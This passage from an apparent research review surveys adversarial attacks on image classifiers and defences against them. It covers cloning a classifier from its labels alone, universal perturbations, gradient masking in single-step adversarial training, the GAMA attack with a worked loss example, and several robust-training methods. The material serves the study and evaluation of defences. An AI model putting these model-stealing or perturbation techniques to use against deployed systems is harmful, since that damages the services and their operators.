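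Training on the stand-in images also passed some of the teacher's robustness to the student. Under PGD attack, a student of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 24.92% accurate, compared with 46.53% for its teacher and 15.24% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

### When the attacker sees only the label

All these methods send gradients through the trained network, so the attacker must have its weights. Many commercial services keep the weights secret and return only a label for each image a customer sends. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, showed that these labels are enough to copy a classifier.

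Their attack trains a generator and a clone in turn. The generator makes a batch of images, the attacker sends them to the target, and the clone learns to give the same labels. The target doesn't provide the gradient that the generator needs to improve, so the attacker takes it from the clone. This works badly at first but improves as the clone comes to resemble the target. As in DeGAN, a discriminator keeps the images close to the proxies, and another loss balances the classes so that the clone doesn't see too few examples of some of them. Sanyal and colleagues found that the balancing loss added about 6 points to the clone's accuracy.

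The target in the main CIFAR-10 test was 95.59% accurate. The clone reached 92.06% with photographs from 40 unrelated classes as proxies, and 84.51% with computer-drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses. The drawn shapes were much less effective on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The clone reached only 43.56% with them, against 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs as proxies and 78.52% for the target.

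The CIFAR-10 attack takes about 8 million queries, or 160 for every image in the original training set. An earlier label-only method required 4 billion. Eight million is still a lot when a service charges for each query, and an operator might notice the traffic. Some services use a common defence of slightly falsifying their reported probabilities while leaving the top label unchanged, but this does not work against the attack because the attack doesn't use the probabilities.

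Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, criticise earlier methods in which the generator and the clone cooperate, because the generator often makes images that the clone already classifies with high confidence. The clone then learns little from the target's outputs. Their own method aims to generate images near the target's class boundaries, where its outputs are more informative.

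The group's methods differ mainly in what an attacker must have.

| Method | Weights | Queries to the target | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class impressions | Yes | None | None |
| NAG | Yes | None | 10,000 training images |
| Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation | Yes | None | None |
| DeGAN | Yes | None | Proxy images |
| Data impressions | Yes | None | None |
| Hard-label model stealing | No | About 8 million | Proxy images or drawn shapes |

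Someone with a good clone can compute perturbations on it and try them on the target. The perturbations may not transfer well even if the clone is accurate, because two networks can label ordinary photographs the same way and still respond differently to perturbed ones.

### Stand-ins cropped from the perturbation itself

Lee and colleagues argue that images optimised against a surrogate's outputs overfit to that surrogate, so perturbations trained on them transfer poorly. The 2018 results give this only limited support. Class impressions lost about 21 points between white-box and black-box attacks, but NAG lost about 26 with real photographs. Mopuri and colleagues got better transfer with class impressions that satisfied three networks at once. Their perturbations changed 68.52% of labels on three other networks, compared with 52% to 61% for single-network versions. However, they had also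 trained the generator against all three networks, which alone could explain the improvement.

Lee and colleagues propose an alternative, PSP-UAP, which takes its stand-in images from the unfinished perturbation. They noticed that a network can classify different parts of a perturbation as different objects. It classified one whole perturbation as a safe, but crops from it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. At each step, PSP-UAP adds the current perturbation to random noise, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles these crops and updates the perturbation with an over-activation loss, giving more weight to the crops it has disturbed least so far. The attack is not entirely data-free, since Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet training images to choose its settings.

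PSP-UAP had an average white-box fooling rate of 89.95% on five networks, compared with 73.89% for class impressions. The 73.89% average is lower than the 76.41% from 2018 mainly because it leaves out VGG-F, the easiest network to fool.

The 16-point gap is not fully reliable because the comparison reuses the 2018 fooling rates for class impressions, which came from networks running in TensorFlow, while Lee and colleagues attacked networks in PyTorch. The two libraries often come with separately trained copies of the same architecture. The GD-UAP rates in the comparison also differ from the 2018 ones, by about 27 points on VGG-16, probably for a similar reason. Comparing fooling rates across papers is therefore unreliable, even for networks with the same name.

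Lee and colleagues also compared PSP-UAP with TRM-UAP, a 2023 over-activation attack, on four further networks, tuning TRM-UAP for each one. In white-box attacks, PSP-UAP averaged 79.8% and TRM-UAP averaged 70.2%. This comparison is better evidence of progress, though it doesn't involve class impressions.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared many losses under the same training conditions. For a given loss, perturbations trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, did about as well as those trained on ImageNet. That makes stand-ins less important for attacking a network that classifies everyday objects, because anyone can download suitable photographs. The result also seems to contradict the 2017 test by Babu's group, in which the data-driven algorithm was much weaker when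 it used photographs of scenes. The newer losses may depend less on the exact images, or COCO may simply be closer to ImageNet than pictures of kitchens and beaches are. Stand-ins remain more useful against, say, a medical classifier, because an attacker may find no images similar to its training data.

### Newer architectures

Most of the networks in these tests are convolutional and date from before 2018. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, including distant ones. Lee and colleagues tried PSP-UAP on DeiT3, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

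| Perturbation made on | Tested on ConvNeXt-B | Tested on DeiT3 | Average on five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.57 | 13.94 | 59.49 |
| DeiT3 | 19.98 | 9.54 | 43.05 |

The attack works well on ConvNeXt-B, the newer convolutional network, so being newer doesn't by itself protect a network. It almost completely fails on DeiT3, where its fooling rate is similar to that of random patterns on the older networks. But the perturbation made from ConvNeXt-B fooled DeiT3 more often than the one made from DeiT3's own weights. As with GD-UAP on ResNet-152, this suggests that the attack is poorly suited to the network more than that the network is robust. Lee and colleagues designed their loss for convolutional networks, and over-activating a transformer's layers may not disturb its output in the same way.

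They suggest that universal attacks made with real images also transfer poorly to transformers, but their transformer results cover only PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP, neither of which uses class impressions. They also don't test vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often use a transformer to process those images. The DeiT3 result is a good reason not to assume that attacks developed on convolutional classifiers will work unchanged on vision-language models.

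## Cheaper robust training and stronger tests of it

Babu's group started working on defences in 2018 by trying to fix FGSM training, which is fast but can leave a network defenceless against PGD. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, on FGSM images made from CIFAR-10. With a bound of 8/255, its accuracy was 96.94% under FGSM and 0% under twenty-step PGD.

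The network classified 96.94% of the perturbed images correctly but only 92.89% of the unaltered ones, which is suspicious in itself because the perturbation was meant to make images harder to classify.

### How single-step training goes wrong

This is gradient masking, a false appearance of robustness that arises when a network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Harmful perturbations still exist within the bound, but FGSM no longer finds them. Suppose that moving an image in some direction raises the loss for the first three levels and lowers it after that. FGSM measures the upward slope at the start, jumps eight levels and lands where the loss is low. PGD takes steps of two levels and would stay near the peak. FGSM training uses only the image at the landing point, so it does not remove the peak.

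According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), early in training FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does. Later, when the loss becomes sharply curved around the training images, FGSM raises it less than PGD does.

In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a small network on handwritten digits and tracked the ratio of its loss on FGSM images to its loss on clean ones. A ratio above 1 means that the attack raises the loss. With FGSM training, the ratio rose at first, then fell quickly and dropped below 1 after about 2,000 updates. From then on, the network was training on "adversarial" images no harder than clean ones. With PGD training, the ratio rose and levelled off.

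Testing with adversarial images made on a surrogate network can expose the problem. On CIFAR-10, Vivek and Babu's FGSM-trained network was 98.54% accurate under white-box FGSM, but only 78.70% accurate when the FGSM images came from VGG-11. The white-box attack was weaker, as it was with GD-UAP on ResNet-152.

### Attacks from earlier versions of the network

Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, had found another source of revealing attacks in earlier versions of the network being tested. They saved a copy after every epoch (one full pass through the training images), computed FGSM images on each copy and tested the finished network on them. Images from the early copies lowered its accuracy much more than images computed on the finished network itself. They proposed reporting the finished network's lowest accuracy across the sets of images from all the copies,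 which they called worst-case performance.

Their training method uses the same idea. It saves a copy of the network each time the training loss falls by another 0.2, and stops once the loss is below 0.5, since later copies would differ little. Each batch mixes clean images, images attacked through the current network and images attacked through one of the saved copies. The method moves on to the next copy every quarter of an epoch. An earlier method, Ensemble Adversarial Training, also attacked through several networks but required training them first, whereas this method gets its copies from the training run itself.

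On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, worst-case accuracy across a series of FGSM attacks was 79.28% with Gray-box Adversarial Training and 56.09% with ordinary FGSM training. Vivek and colleagues did not try PGD, the attack that had exposed the weakness of FGSM training.

There are two reasons to doubt the 79.28% figure. First, ResNet-18s trained with good multi-step methods later scored only 55% to 57% under plain FGSM, so the 2018 network would have to be far more robust than these later networks. Second, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 65.43% at 8/255 to 67.41% at 16/255. The larger bound allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the bound. The attack must have missed harmful perturbations, which suggests that some gradient masking remained. Three of the group's 2020 papers tested defences with PGD, but their main comparisons omit Gray-box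 Adversarial Training.

The test is probably the lasting contribution, rather than the training method. It showed that a network's resistance to FGSM images generated from that same network is weak evidence of robustness.

### Keeping the gradient honest

The group's next methods targeted gradient masking directly. In *Regularizer to Mitigate Gradient Masking Effect During Single-Step Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Baburaj and Babu (2019) added a training penalty for differences between the network's scores on two perturbed versions of each image, one made with plain FGSM and the other with FGSM from a random starting point. If the loss is smooth around the image, the two versions should get similar scores.

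In 2020, Vivek and Babu treated masking as overfitting and used a standard remedy, dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training. Dropout is usually applied only near the end of a network, where it had done little for robustness. Vivek and Babu applied it after every nonlinear layer, starting at a rate of 50% for CIFAR-10 and reducing it to zero halfway through training. Accuracy under seven-step PGD was 45.66%, compared with 47.23% for PGD training, and an epoch took 187 seconds instead of 820. Accuracy on clean images was also lower, at 82.01% compared with 85.70%.

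In *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020) used no adversarial images and trained a network to give similar scores to a photograph and a version of it with fewer brightness levels. The network was 34.4% accurate under a 1,000-step PGD attack, compared with 47.0% for one trained with PGD.

### The GAMA attack

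As defences improve, testing them requires stronger attacks. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. It may therefore push the input towards a wrong class whose boundary is too far away to reach, and miss a nearer one. Restarting from random points or targeting each wrong class in turn helps, but both take more computation.

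Sriramanan and colleagues proposed the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, or GAMA, which maximises

$$L = \max_{j\neq y} f_j(\tilde{x}) - f_y(\tilde{x}) + \lambda\,\|f(\tilde{x})-f(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $f_j(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$ for the perturbed image $\tilde{x}$, $x$ is the clean image and $y$ is the correct class. The first two terms are the margin, which is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. The margin is positive when the network misclassifies the perturbed image. The last term is the squared distance between the network's probabilities for the clean and perturbed images, weighted by $\lambda$.

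Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The clean image has probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the perturbed one has (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The margin is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the attack has not yet succeeded. The probabilities have changed by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the squares of these changes sum to 0.08. With a weight of 10, the distance term is 0.8 and the total is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6.

The distance term is most useful earlier, before the attack has settled on a class. Suppose the first step had only produced (0.66, 0.19, 0.15). The second class is still the most probable wrong one, so the margin alone would push the image towards it, even though its probability has fallen. The gradient of the distance term multiplies each change by $2\lambda$, here 20, giving the three classes weights of −0.8, −0.2 and +1.0. The margin adds −1, +1 and 0. The totals are −1.8, +0.8 and +1.0, so the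 attack now pushes hardest towards the third class.

If the distance term stayed, the attack might change the probabilities a lot but leave the correct class on top. Sriramanan and colleagues therefore start the term's weight, $\lambda$, at 50 and reduce it to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps. They also start the attack by randomly moving every colour value up or down by the maximum allowed amount.

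To see which parts of the attack mattered, they tested it on a network that other researchers had trained with TRADES. This multi-step method trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to change its output as little as possible when those images are perturbed. Ordinary PGD left the network 55.61% accurate. Using the margin between probabilities reduced this to 53.94%, adding the distance term to 53.73%, and the full attack with the random start to 53.29%. On this network, most of the 2.3-point improvement over PGD came from the margin, which earlier attacks had already used, and only about 0.2 points came from the new distance term.

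GAMA is still a good attack for the computation it needs. AutoAttack, the usual standard, runs four different attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Sriramanan and colleagues compared the two on twelve networks with at least some robustness, and a single run of GAMA was always within 0.75 points of AutoAttack. GAMA took about five minutes to test a ResNet-18 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

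### Guided Adversarial Training

The same distance term works better in single-step training, where the attack's first direction is its only one. Guided Adversarial Training (GAT) is a different method from the 2018 one with the same abbreviation. For each CIFAR-10 image, it adds random noise of 4/255, takes one gradient step of 8/255 and clips the result to the bound. The step increases the cross-entropy loss plus the weighted distance, but every other iteration omits the distance to vary the attacks. Training then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the clean image plus the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs. Reducing this distance smooths the network around the image, which discourages masking.

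The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The fast method, which Wong and colleagues had published earlier in 2020, uses FGSM from a random start.

| Network and training | Attack used in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FGSM training | Single-step | 92.89 | 96.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, fast method | Single-step | 82.83 | 54.09 | 46.41 | 43.12 |
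| ResNet-18, 2019 penalty | Single-step | 82.29 | 55.04 | 46.23 | 43.72 |
| ResNet-18, Guided Adversarial Training | Single-step | 80.49 | 57.37 | 53.13 | 47.30 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | Multi-step | 82.67 | 54.60 | 47.35 | 44.57 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | Multi-step | 81.73 | 57.39 | 52.39 | 48.75 |
| WideResNet-34, fast method | Single-step | 82.05 | 53.79 | 46.35 | 43.14 |
| WideResNet-34, Guided Adversarial Training | Single-step | 85.17 | 61.93 | 55.34 | 50.27 |
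| WideResNet-34, TRADES | Multi-step | 84.92 | 61.06 | 55.79 | 53.18 |

On ResNet-18, Guided Adversarial Training beat the fast method by about four points under AutoAttack, and also beat PGD training. Using the larger WideResNet-34 added another three points but did not improve the fast method. TRADES remained ahead on both networks, though its lead on WideResNet-34 is slightly overstated because its network was tested with a bound of 0.031, just under 8/255.

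On ResNet-18, the single-step method Guided Adversarial Training appears slightly more robust than TRADES under 20-step PGD, but AutoAttack, a stronger test, reverses the order. Accuracy is nearly six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for Guided Adversarial Training, and less than four points lower for TRADES.

Sriramanan and colleagues also added guided attacks to TRADES, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose by less than a percentage point on ResNet-18 and by 0.14 points on WideResNet-34. TRADES uses a ten-step attack, so later steps can correct a poor first step.

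### Larger perturbations

All these tests use a perturbation bound of 8/255, a change that people hardly notice on CIFAR-10. An attacker can make larger changes, but ordinary adversarial training works badly at larger bounds. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that doubling the training bound to 16/255 cut the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 81.12% to 64.93%. Some perturbations of that size change what a person sees. For example, a perturbed frog may start to look like a deer, but the network is still trained to label it "frog".

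Once the bound passes 12/255, their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, treats perturbations that add features of another class differently from those that don't. A gradient attack on a robust network tends to add such features, so the training target becomes a mixture of the network's answers for the clean image and for a strongly perturbed one. In alternate iterations, the attack includes a penalty for visible change, based on a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The perturbed image should then still look like its original class, and the network learns to keep its answer.

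On WideResNet-34, Addepalli and colleagues' method reached 58.04% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. AWP, a form of TRADES that also trains against harmful changes to the weights, reached 56.17%, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues emphasise accuracy under two attacks that use no gradients and usually leave the object recognisable. Their method reached 35.31% under these attacks, compared with 30.87% for AWP. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, the figures were 26.57% and 23.11%.

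The new method does better on both measures, but its true robustness at 16/255 is uncertain because nobody labelled the perturbed test images. The gradient-free attacks may miss stronger perturbations that leave the object recognisable, and AutoAttack's error count may include images that a person would also label differently after the perturbation.

### More varied training images

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. An easy way to get more is augmentation, which alters existing photographs, but strong changes of colour and contrast had improved ordinary training without improving robustness. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) found that these changes reduced a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11%. They argue that heavy recolouring may leave the object in a photograph the same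 but changes the pixel values greatly, and adversarial perturbations act on pixels.

Their solution is to train on a simple version of each photograph, only shifted and perhaps mirrored, and two heavily altered versions. The simple and altered versions use separate batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a common range, and an additional loss penalises differences between the network's outputs for all the versions. In a test with three altered versions, sharing the layers lowered robust accuracy from 51.81% to 43.57%. To save time, training uses two attack steps instead of ten and increases the bound gradually, which helps to prevent masking.

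On WideResNet-34, this method reached 88.90% accuracy on clean images and 56.96% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.10% and 55.87% for AWP with averaged weights. On ResNet-18, it took slightly less time per epoch than AWP. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training was about one percentage point more accurate under attack but nearly four points less accurate on clean images, so the choice between them depends on how often an operator expects attacks.

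The comparison also includes the group's 2021 method based on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. With two attack steps, the method reached 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), a workshop paper from the group, concerns robustness guarantees under more than one kind of bound.

The 2022 papers compare their methods with the entries then on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, so their scores reflect the state of research in 2022, not the best results now. The scores were not overall records on CIFAR-10 either. In 2020, a network that other researchers had trained with extra images scored 59.65% against five runs of GAMA, while Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training later scored 58.48% against one run.

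### Who benefits from a stronger attack

In the broader impact statement that ends the GAMA paper, Sriramanan and colleagues write that developers can use the attack to find a system's worst-case behaviour before releasing it. They accept that a "bad-actor" could use it too, but argue that this requires the network's full architecture and weights. They call that "a relatively rare scenario" because companies often keep weights confidential.

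A five-minute test that comes close to AutoAttack does make it easier to catch a bad defence early, as claimed. But the statement that GAMA "reliably bounds" worst-case performance is too strong, because any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

The argument that attackers won't have a network's weights is weaker. Sriramanan and colleagues tested GAMA on nine defended networks whose creators had shared the weights, and they released their own trained networks too. Many developers now publish the weights of far more capable models, which anyone can download and attack directly.

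Keeping a network's weights secret doesn't rule out an attack either, because perturbations made on one network can fool another. Vivek and colleagues warned in 2018 that this makes simple black-box attacks possible. In the bit-plane paper, Addepalli and colleagues computed FGSM images on a VGG-19 surrogate and cut an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.3% to 36.11%. An attacker with no suitable surrogate might make one by training a copy on the target's outputs, as Sanyal and colleagues did two years after the GAMA paper.

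Keeping the weights secret does help protect a network that is already robust, as Mądry and colleagues had also found. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 was still 80.24% accurate on the same VGG-19 images, but white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to about 47%.

Even so, publishing GAMA probably did little harm, for a reason the statement doesn't give. Seven-step PGD already reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, so a stronger white-box attack can't lower it further. On the defended networks, GAMA lowered accuracy by about 2 to 5 points more than PGD with the same number of steps. That difference can change which of two defences a developer chooses, but it matters less to an attacker, who can often try another photograph if one fails.
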